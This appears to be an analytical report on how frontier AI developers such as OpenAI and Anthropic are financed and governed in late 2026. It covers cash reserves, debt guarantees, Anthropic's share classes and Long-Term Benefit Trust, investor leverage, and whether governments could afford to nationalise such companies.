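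OpenAI does not appear to be about to run out of money. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is mostly cash and investments, it would last about three years at the rate OpenAI is expected to use cash in 2027. Its longer-term plans require more. A July presentation projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting this year's $45 billion leaves $233 billion, and the $130 billion would cover a little over half of that.

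OpenAI's difficulty is also partly due to the price it is asking. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is still 47 per cent higher than in its $122 billion round, and it might have filled the new round quickly at a lower valuation. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to go public below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves.

Investors treat Anthropic and OpenAI so differently mainly because of their losses. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents for each dollar of sales. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for each dollar of sales. The companies record sales through cloud providers differently, which explains part of the gap in revenue but cannot explain such a large gap in losses. An investor in both companies told the *Financial Times*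 that their valuations should be more than 20 per cent apart.

In late 2026 OpenAI was a weak prospect for both lenders and shareholders. A lender earns only the agreed interest, so it cares mostly about whether the payments will arrive. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive. A shareholder is paying for future growth, and OpenAI's forecast that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027 is harder to believe after two flat months. Anthropic's listing also hurt OpenAI, because investors who want a stake in a frontier developer can now buy and sell one on any trading day. They have little reason to accept OpenAI's private shares, which are harder to sell, without a discount.

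A funding shortage can also worsen over time, because a developer that raises less money can rent less compute, which tends to lead to weaker models, lower sales and more difficulty raising the next round. When sales are rising, the same cycle helps the developer. Epoch AI made its conclusion conditional on the developers and their market continuing to grow. OpenAI's two flat months in the autumn offer an early look at what happens when growth pauses, but they are limited evidence, and a successful model could restart growth.

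Financing has also become more expensive for everyone. Ortutay attributes this to inflation fears and the industry's enormous need for cash, and notes that several technology companies have recently withdrawn plans to go public.

### What guarantees do when demand falls

A supplier's guarantee doesn't remove the risk that a developer will stop paying. It moves the risk from the lender to the supplier.

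If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion of the TPU debt outstanding and the racks sold for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get their $30 billion back, the B lenders would get $2 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. If the racks sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get all of it plus another $15 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would lose everything. The A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion. The real exposure would be lower than $34.5 billion, because the lenders release the money in stages and Anthropic repays it as it goes.

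The racks would sell for $32 billion only if other companies wanted them badly, and few would if Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had fallen. Broadcom would also be selling fewer new chips, so it would have to pay on its guarantee just as its income dropped. Banks call this wrong-way risk, the risk that a guarantor is weakest when its guarantee is needed.

The guarantors' finances were under some strain in late 2026. S&P put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade on 25 November, according to Huxiu, and Nvidia's shares fell 8 per cent on 4 December after a Senate hearing and the news of OpenAI's flat revenue. Alphabet, which stands behind the data centre loans, had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion, and the cost of insuring its debt against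 default reached a record. All of these companies can probably still meet their promises. But lenders charge more when a guarantor is weaker, so trouble at one developer could raise borrowing costs for the others. State guarantees appeal to developers partly because a government's credit doesn't depend on chip sales.

Signs of demand were mixed. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that its customers still wanted more capacity than it could supply. In early December, The Information reported on unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

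### Who could carry on without lenders

If lending stopped, Google and Meta would have the least trouble. In the third quarter, Meta's operations generated about $32.8 billion in cash, and its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion. Alphabet's operations generated about $42 billion, and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion. Each could have paid for more than 80 per cent of a record quarter's spending with that cash, and avoided the rest by building a little more slowly.

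SpaceXAI would depend on its parent, SpaceX, for funding. SpaceX has the proceeds of its June offering, but S&P expects it to keep spending more than it earns.

If lenders stopped lending, Anthropic could probably keep running the compute it already has, using the money from its share offering and its revenue, which reached an annualised $81 billion in October. Some of that compute is less secure, because either side can cancel the contract for the Colossus sites, which runs to May 2029, on ninety days' notice. Expansion would suffer most, because the next special purpose vehicle would have nobody to borrow from.

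OpenAI's $130 billion would cover its losses for a while, but it rents most of its compute from companies that must themselves raise money to build it. Oracle has said that it has all the funding it needs for its OpenAI contracts. If it is wrong, the data centres could be left unfinished even though OpenAI has the money to rent them. A long freeze in lending would therefore favour Google and Meta, which own much of their computing capacity and can pay for more from profits.

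## Do investors and lenders gain control with their money?

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 and a private share sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, and the company's seven founders ended up with more voting power than before. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it first filed in October, sets out the terms. They are a good test of whether those who fund a frontier developer decide what it does.

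### Anthropic's five classes of share

Two of the five classes give their holders a claim on profits. The other three exist only to assign votes.

| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
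| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few listed matters |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides shareholder proposals, and Founder LLC can win it with its single share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

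The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, these shares make up about 13 per cent of the company and a fifth of Class A, and they bring the founders' total to roughly 60 per cent of the general vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of this equity. Together they would then own less than 3 per cent of Anthropic but could still outvote everyone else.

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, it votes in the same proportions as Class A, which would largely leave the decision to outside investors. The share lapses if Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

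The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the plan, which gave existing investors a chance to object. Under the earlier charter, which loops (2026) describes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director themselves. The founders' vote now decides that seat too.

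### The trust's majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*.

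The trustees can do little beyond electing and removing directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Who really has a say at Anthropic before the IPO* (2026, in German) says the trust can stop company decisions, but it would have to do so through its directors. That power is still considerable because a board appoints the management, so four directors who agreed could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

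The trust's board majority is weaker in practice than on paper. In October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, so its directors held three of the six occupied seats, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

Another weakness is in one of the trust's four seats, the "designated" seat. ifeng's *Anthropic Nears Its IPO* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and put the question to a staff vote. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but exempts companies in which one party controls most of the board. If the founders' three directors and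 the trust's other three disagreed, the director in the designated seat would cast the deciding vote.

In the earlier charter, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required a large majority in several share classes and the trust's consent. But the trust agreement was unpublished, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors have less than half of the general vote, and Amazon and Google have none of it, so outside investors cannot overrule the trust alone while the founders vote together. The trust is therefore well protected against investors but much less so against the people it oversees.

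The trust's position at Anthropic should get stronger over time. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough founders have left, though he sees it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. After the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An investor who then bought most of the Class A shares might need three annual elections to fill the three general seats, and the trust would still choose the other four directors.

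### What Amazon, Google and the chip companies hold

After Anthropic's listing, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They had invested about $51 billion in total, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. All of those shares are Class N. Converting the rest of its notes, a form of debt that turns into shares, would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6 per cent, but the terms cap conversion at 12 per cent and Amazon chose not to waive the cap.

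Google's stake includes $10 billion of the $26 billion private sale. The other buyers, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, also received non-voting shares.

These companies have good reasons to accept such terms. Non-voting shares rise in value as much as voting shares, and holding votes could attract scrutiny from competition authorities. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes, even without votes, create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

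Ordinary investors have also become used to having little say. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41 per cent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. He also found that technology companies with this structure had beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. That doesn't show that founder control causes good results, since the companies investors want most are the ones that can insist on it.

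Amazon and Google have more influence over Anthropic through their contracts than through their shares. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, however much capacity it uses. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on those sales, can see Anthropic's prices, and sell rival models to many of the same customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may put their own compute needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

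None of this gives Amazon or Google a formal say over what Anthropic trains or releases. Zinner cautions that a supplier with such contract rights has not necessarily used them to pressure the company. But a supplier could threaten to delay new capacity without owning any shares, and a customer in Anthropic's position would take that threat seriously.

### How other developers divide money and control

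| Developer | Who chooses the directors | What outside investors hold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four and the founders three | Shares with no votes or too few to win |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, chooses all of them | Most of the shares, but no right to appoint a director |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who has more than half of the votes | Shares with a minority of the votes |
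| SpaceXAI | It is a division of SpaceX, where Elon Musk has shares with extra votes | Shares in SpaceX only |
| Google | It belongs to Alphabet, where the two founders have about half of the votes | Shares in Alphabet only |

OpenAI separated money from control differently. Until 2025 the directors of a non-profit controlled its for-profit subsidiary. That October OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, and gave its investors ordinary shares. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took 26 per cent and kept the right to appoint and replace every director of the new corporation. Microsoft received about 27 per cent. The $122 billion that OpenAI has raised since would have reduced each stake to a little under a quarter of the company.

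Microsoft has no right to a seat on OpenAI's board, but it got a licence to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Earlier, in March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished reviewing whether the relationship amounted to a merger. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy in 2019 but had not taken control since.

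The attorneys general of Delaware and California gained more say over safety at OpenAI than Microsoft did, though neither state had invested. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring, because they oversee charities. Under the terms they obtained, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model, and directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety.

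At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' special shares carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg can therefore outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined while owning less than 15 per cent of its shares. But selling new shares to raise capital can reduce a founder's voting power. Suppose a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 per cent. If the company then sells 20 new ordinary shares, the founder has 100 of 210 votes, or 48 per cent, and loses the majority.

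This could matter to Meta, which was considering selling a record $95 billion of shares in late October, KSL reported. A company can avoid the problem by selling non-voting shares, which Alphabet already has. Anthropic avoids it with a Class F share that keeps 50.1 per cent of the vote however many Class A shares the company sells.

Google and SpaceXAI have no outside investors of their own, and at both companies whoever provides the money makes the decisions. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure of the kind non-profits use. Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported at the time. DeepMind's leaders could threaten to resign, but they had no other source of money for the laboratory and owned none of its assets.

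### The reversal at OpenAI in 2023

Investors without votes can still overcome a board's decision. On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit used their full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

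Altman returned four days after the board removed him, following a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

The staff were probably decisive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres OpenAI used, so it could have continued much of the work without the company. Employees also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The directors controlled the assets, but the people they could not replace were ready to leave, which is the weakness Hart saw in ownership.

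If the staff had backed the board, Microsoft would have had no legal means of reinstating Altman. Anthropic's charter gives employees a formal vote on the designated director, but it does not stop them from leaving.

Legally protected boards sometimes resist the companies that fund them. Unilever agreed to an independent board for its ice cream brand Ben & Jerry's, and in 2021 the brand announced that it would end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven US states responded by selling almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. Unilever could not easily remove the directors, so it sold the Israeli business to a local company. Unilever got its way on that decision without gaining control of the board.

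### Conditions attached to the money

Investors can also make their funding conditional on changes they want. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in March 2025, reserved the right to cut the total to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. It had other reasons to do so, but keeping the old structure could have cost it up to $20 billion in funding.

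Anthropic accepted funding conditions tied to its performance. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares in stages, as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Terms like these don't change anyone's voting power, but they make some decisions more expensive. If Anthropic held back a model for six months over a safety concern and missed a revenue target, it could lose access to Google's money just as its sales fell.

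The listing weakened this pressure. Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion of their conditional money at once as part of the private sale, leaving $10 billion from Google and up to $2.5 billion from AMD subject to conditions.

Lenders, and Broadcom as guarantor of Anthropic's TPU debt, have most of their power after a default. Broadcom has also offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent, with 9 per cent interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Broadcom would then be Anthropic's supplier, guarantor, lender and shareholder, but would have no vote in any of those roles.

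A company that rents out computing capacity can act faster than a lender. SpaceX, whose own AI division competes with Anthropic, can end the Colossus contract on ninety days' notice even if Anthropic has done nothing wrong. The clause also lets Anthropic leave, but in a chip shortage it favors SpaceX, which owns the chips.

### Gulf state investors

Gulf state funds have bought stakes in several frontier developers, usually without gaining much formal power. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, has invested in OpenAI, in Anthropic, and in Musk's AI company before it became part of SpaceX. In 2024 a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought nearly $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Those shares had no votes, and Anthropic refused to let Saudi investors bid, citing national security.

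A year later Anthropic decided to seek Gulf money directly. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that he wanted the money on narrow, purely financial terms, but conceded that such terms would not remove all influence. An investor who might join the next round gains some soft power over the company, because the company wants that investor to buy more shares.

The United Arab Emirates has a closer relationship with OpenAI. The Emirati company G42 agreed in 2025 to build a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to operate with Oracle, and Emirati investors helped lead the share sale that OpenAI struggled to complete in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's main publicly known concession was the lower valuation. The Foundation appoints every director, so an Emirati fund could get a board seat only if the Foundation agreed. The Emirates' most visible gains from their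 AI investments are computing capacity at home and easier access to American chips. This gives them some say over where OpenAI builds data centres, but they have no publicly known say over what it trains.

### When the cash runs out

In Aghion and Bolton's theory of contingent control, the financier takes over when results are bad. Anthropic's charter contains no such trigger. The Class F share depends on how many founders stay, not on earnings. A sceptic could still argue, in line with the theory, that a charter protects founders only while the company can pay its bills.

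Control could still change hands in ways the charter doesn't provide for. If Anthropic needed a rescue, a new investor could demand that the founders give up the Class F share first. The founders would have the votes to refuse, but refusing might lead to insolvency. In a US bankruptcy, a court can approve a plan that cancels all existing shares, including Class F and Class T, and gives new ones to the creditors. The creditors would have no duty to set up another trust. So the sceptic is right about a company that has run out of money, and how much this matters in practice depends on how close each developer is to that point.

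Anthropic is a long way from running out of money. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Even with no revenue, that money would cover its contractual payments for about three and a half years at the rate required over the next year, although the payments will grow.

OpenAI is more exposed because its cash will not cover the losses it projects up to 2030. It will have to raise more from investors, who would be in a stronger position to set terms if sales were slow. An investor or lender who wanted to change the Foundation's rights would also have to deal with the two attorneys general.

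Founders can keep control if they have enough cash or profit to turn down an offer, or several financiers competing to fund them. They also have to stay united and keep their key staff. Anthropic's founders met all of these conditions in late 2026. Founders lose control when they depend on a single financier to pay the next bill. Even before then, they can lose a particular decision if the staff side with the investors, as happened to OpenAI's board. DeepMind's founders gave up control when they sold the company, and no later success could restore it.

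Even founders with voting control may feel unable to use it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow its frontier work unless the whole industry does, because it expects to lose its business to rivals if it falls behind.

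## Could a government afford to own a frontier AI developer?

The United States could afford the yearly cost of running a frontier developer. Buying one at late-2026 share prices would cost far more, and a mid-sized country acting alone could afford neither. When a government buys a company, money moves from taxpayers or lenders to shareholders, and the country still has the same engineers, chips and power stations. The yearly spending on chips, electricity and staff, however, uses up resources that could have gone to hospitals or other industries.

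### The price of the shares

Anthropic's market value ranged from $1.4 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in its first weeks on the stock market. The higher figure is implied by the share price that Forlini reported on 4 December. Adding OpenAI at the valuation it was seeking gives about $3.4 trillion for the pair. Shareholders usually also expect a premium in a takeover.

The US government would have to borrow the money. It borrowed $1.99 trillion in the fiscal year to September 2026 and owes more than $40 trillion (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026). Paying $2.2 trillion for Anthropic would more than double a year's borrowing, and interest at 5 per cent would be $110 billion a year. In October, nervous bond investors pushed yields on ten-year and thirty-year US government debt to 24-year highs (Harring, *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2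 trillion for fiscal 2026*, 2026). If the purchase raised the average rate on the existing debt by a tenth of a percentage point, the government would eventually pay another $40 billion a year.

The country as a whole would lose much less than this, because the interest goes to bondholders, many of them former Anthropic shareholders. But payments to foreign shareholders, such as the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, would leave the country, and taxes would discourage some work and investment. Guidance that the US budget office issued in 1992 put the loss from taxes at 25 cents for each dollar raised, or about $27 billion a year if taxes covered all the interest. Anthropic's profits could cover some of the interest, but the company made a small operating loss in the third quarter.

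Even then, the government would not control the company. The non-voting shares that Amazon and Google hold generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the founders' Class F share would still carry more votes than all the ordinary shares combined, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. To control Anthropic, a government would need the consent of the founders and the trustees, or a law that overrode the charter.

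### A year's running costs

Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $70 billion at an annual rate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the same quarter, or $94 billion at an annual rate, based on its revenue and operating loss.

These totals include some costs that use no resources, such as a $2 billion non-cash charge at Anthropic for matching employees' donations to charity. But the totals are rising fast. Anthropic's operating expenses grew by 65 per cent in one quarter, mostly because it rented expensive computing capacity at short notice. A new owner would also inherit the company's long-term spending commitments.

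In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue covered 97 per cent of its costs and OpenAI's covered 43 per cent. At those rates, a government that kept charging customers would have to pay the remaining costs, about $2 billion a year for Anthropic and $54 billion for OpenAI. If it gave the models away, it would have to pay all the costs.

The table compares OpenAI's full yearly cost of $94 billion and Anthropic's price of $2.2 trillion with the resources of four possible owners. National figures are rounded. The American row covers only federal spending, while the others include lower levels of government.

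| | National income | Government spending | Yearly borrowing | OpenAI's yearly cost as a share of income | OpenAI's yearly cost as a share of government spending | Anthropic's price as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $2.0 trillion | 0.3% | 1.3% | 7% |
| China | $20 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $0.8 trillion | 0.5% | 2.2% | 11% |
| Spain | $2 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.05 trillion | 4.7% | 10% | 110% |
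| European Union members together | $22 trillion | $10.8 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 0.4% | 0.9% | 10% |

The American figures resemble those for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, calculated that each took about 0.4 per cent of national income in its most expensive year, when the Manhattan Project took 1 per cent of federal spending and Apollo took 2.2 per cent. Running OpenAI would take a share of the budget between those two. Running OpenAI and Anthropic together, for $164 billion a year, would match Apollo's share.

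Apollo's budget fell after its peak, but nobody knows when AI spending will peak. If OpenAI's costs doubled twice more, they would take up 5 per cent of today's federal budget, more than twice Apollo's share. Still, the US government could afford the yearly cost of $94 billion, which is about five weeks of interest on its debt, though Congress would have to be as committed to the project as it once was to a moon landing.

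Spain could not afford to own a frontier AI developer alone. The yearly cost would nearly triple its borrowing and would be more than twice what it spends on defence. It can still afford to develop models that lag behind the frontier, and it already runs a public AI lab, as do Switzerland and Singapore.

European countries could together afford a frontier developer, which would cost about 0.4 per cent of their combined income. The EU's own budget is only about $220 billion a year, and one developer would use more than 40 per cent of it, so national governments would have to contribute directly and agree on who ran the organisation. The United States would almost certainly block a foreign government's bid for OpenAI or Anthropic, so Europe and China would have to build their own developers. Matching either company's expected 5 to 6 GW would cost $300 billion to $360 billion at Nvidia's latest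 price, a little more than China's five-year budget for its state network.

### Do states borrow more cheaply?

Supporters of public ownership can argue that a state would run the same data centres for less because it borrows at lower rates. Epoch AI's yearly cost rates imply that private investors want a return of about 11.5 per cent. If a government paid 5 per cent instead, a 1 GW site worth $50 billion would cost about $9 billion a year rather than $11.3 billion. Over 10 GW, this would save $23 billion a year.

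A government would not really save the full 6.5 percentage points between 11.5 and 5 per cent, because part of that gap compensates investors for the chance that a project fails. If one project in thirty failed completely each year, investors would need about 3.3 points of extra return to cover the losses. A government would face the same failures and cover the losses from taxes. Its lenders accept 5 per cent because taxpayers stand behind the debt, however risky the data centre is.

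The rest of the gap compensates investors for bearing uncertainty, and here the state may have an advantage. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind set out the argument in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970). Suppose n people share a gamble equally. If s is the gamble's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its results vary, and *a* measures how much people dislike risk, bearing the risk costs each person about ½*a*(s/n)². The total cost is about ½*a*s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

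A project with an even chance of gaining or losing $100 billion, spread over 150 million taxpayers, is a bet of $667 each. On a common assumption about risk aversion, someone with $50,000 to spend would pay about $9 to avoid that bet, or $1.3 billion for all taxpayers together. If 10,000 investors with $50 million each shared the same project, each would face a bet of $10 million and would pay about $2 million to avoid it, or $20 billion in total.

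Arrow and Lind's result depends on the project's returns being unrelated to people's other income, which isn't true of AI. An AI slump would cut share prices, investment and tax receipts just as a state developer needed more money. Spreading a loss among more people doesn't help much if they are all already poorer. Stock markets also spread risk widely, since pension funds hold shares in Amazon, Alphabet and now Anthropic. The state's advantage is therefore probably smaller than the second example suggests. It would be largest compared with private lending, where a few funds hold large parts of a single deal.

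### Firms that expect a rescue

A state developer might also spend money less carefully. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied state enterprises under socialism, found that governments kept loss-making firms alive with subsidies, tax relief and easy credit, so managers had little reason to control costs. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986) contrasts these firms with ones that must cover their costs or close.

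Rescues happen even when the government is trying to be sensible. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained why in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). Suppose a weak project costs $10 billion to start and another $10 billion to finish, and then returns $12 billion. Starting it would lose $8 billion overall. But once the first $10 billion is spent, finishing the project brings in $12 billion for another $10 billion, so an owner with enough money will pay. Managers who foresee this have little reason to drop weak projects. A lender who cannot afford the second payment can credibly threaten to stop.

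Private ownership does not fully remove the problem, because a government may also rescue a private developer. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes a "bailout trap" in an invented scenario. Officials pressure Anthropic, its investors lose confidence, and it can no longer pay for the computing it has promised to buy. Because Anthropic's failure would damage the large cloud companies, the government guarantees its loans and demands board seats and more oversight in return. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

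A soft budget has one advantage for safety, because a developer sure of its budget can hold back a model without risking its funding. Whether it would depends on what its government wants, and a government that fears falling behind a rival state may not allow a pause either.

### Compensation

The US constitution lets the government take private property for public use, but it must pay just compensation, which normally means the market price. Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's plan to take the property, so officials could not announce a seizure and then pay less because the shares had fallen. Model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, are probably protected too, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose.

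A president acting without Congress would also face a legal obstacle. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

It might be cheaper for Congress to try to take only Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares, which control the board, and leave the rest with investors. The compensation might be small because those classes pay their holders nothing, but this is untested. The founders would surely argue that control of a trillion-dollar company is worth a great deal, and ordinary shareholders might also sue if the share price fell. Strict regulation can also lower a company's value, and the government usually owes no compensation for it unless it goes very far.

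jhallard sets such legal questions aside, on the assumption that a government that cares enough will change the law. That is plausible in an emergency, but changing the law takes time, and a developer's key staff could leave in the meantime.

### People, knowledge and chips

Researchers are free to resign, and California law lets them join a competitor straight away. According to jhallard, a researcher at the 99th percentile can earn about 50 times as much as one at the 75th, and the work of a handful of people can decide whether a developer leads. Many of them are already rich enough to leave on principle. In jhallard's scenario, three or four senior people leave within a month of a government order to retrain a model, and the resulting reorganisation slows everyone else.

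The government could afford to match researchers' pay. A thousand researchers at $10 million each would cost $10 billion a year, about a tenth of OpenAI's running costs. The difficulty is political, because the general federal pay scale stops at about $200,000.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, objects to a 2024 proposal for the US government to build its own chips, data centres and models, mainly because of the difficulty of hiring. He doubts that affordable, mission-driven AI experts exist, and says people will keep leaving government until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. The early OpenAI is a partial counterexample, since it attracted leading researchers as a non-profit that offered them little chance of getting rich. But those researchers chose to join, whereas the staff of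 a nationalised company would not have chosen to work for the government.

Some of a developer's knowledge exists only in its staff's heads. jhallard reports that labs have no fixed recipe for a good model, and that researchers often cannot explain why an experiment worked. Meta hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, with some pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but had still not caught up when jhallard wrote in 2026. A government that took OpenAI's buildings, chips and model weights could keep running the existing models, but it might struggle to train the next one without the staff. This problem will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research.

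Congress's budget process would also cause problems. Congress approves most agencies' budgets year by year, and the law forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not provided. Frontier developers sign multiyear computing contracts, and their plans change quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI predicted that it would use $25 billion of cash that year, but by December it expected to use $45 billion (Yang Liang, 2026, *OpenAI's cash burn expected to reach $45 billion this year*, in Chinese). A public agency would have needed an extra $20 billion from Congress within months. A government corporation that could borrow and kept its customers' payments would have more freedom.

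Even a government with enough money might not get enough chips, since Nvidia expects shortages until at least 2028. The US government can use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to have its orders filled first. It could also take over a working data centre, which jhallard thinks another developer with the right skills could put to use within weeks. European governments have no such power over American suppliers, and China faces US export controls.

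### Taking over a failed developer

Compensation would cost much less if a developer had already failed. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in August 2026 that the United States wait for that to happen before taking over the two companies. They think both may prove unprofitable, because models become outdated within months and free ones are close behind. Under their plan, the government would then split each company in two. Research would go to bodies like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, and data centres would be run like public water or electricity utilities, with regulated fees. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and researchers would get civil-service pay.

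A government could buy a developer for much less if the developer were bankrupt. Shareholders of a bankrupt company usually receive little or nothing, and a buyer can often choose the assets it wants and leave expensive contracts behind. If OpenAI were sold this way, the companies that built data centres for it would bear much of the loss.

But the proposal assumes that AI revenue has disappointed, which would make a developer cheaper to buy but leave the government with larger losses to cover. Schneier and Sanders point to the $200 billion a year that Congress already spends on research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic together cost $164 billion a year, or 82 per cent of that, and their combined operating losses ran at $56 billion a year in the third quarter. Schneier and Sanders would save money by ending the duplicate training runs that competition encourages. Even so, a public lab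 with a quarter of the two companies' combined budget would cost $41 billion a year, close to the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which funds most of the government's medical research.

The pay proposal is the weakest part of Schneier and Sanders's plan. They praise the talent of the companies' scientists and engineers, then suggest that anyone unhappy with civil-service pay can leave. They argue that a crash might leave few private labs able to pay more, but Google and Meta probably still could, since they fund their AI work from advertising. Most national laboratories don't use civil-service pay anyway, because the government owns them but private contractors run them and employ the staff. Lockwood considers these partnerships, in which the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation work with industry, the better model for public AI.

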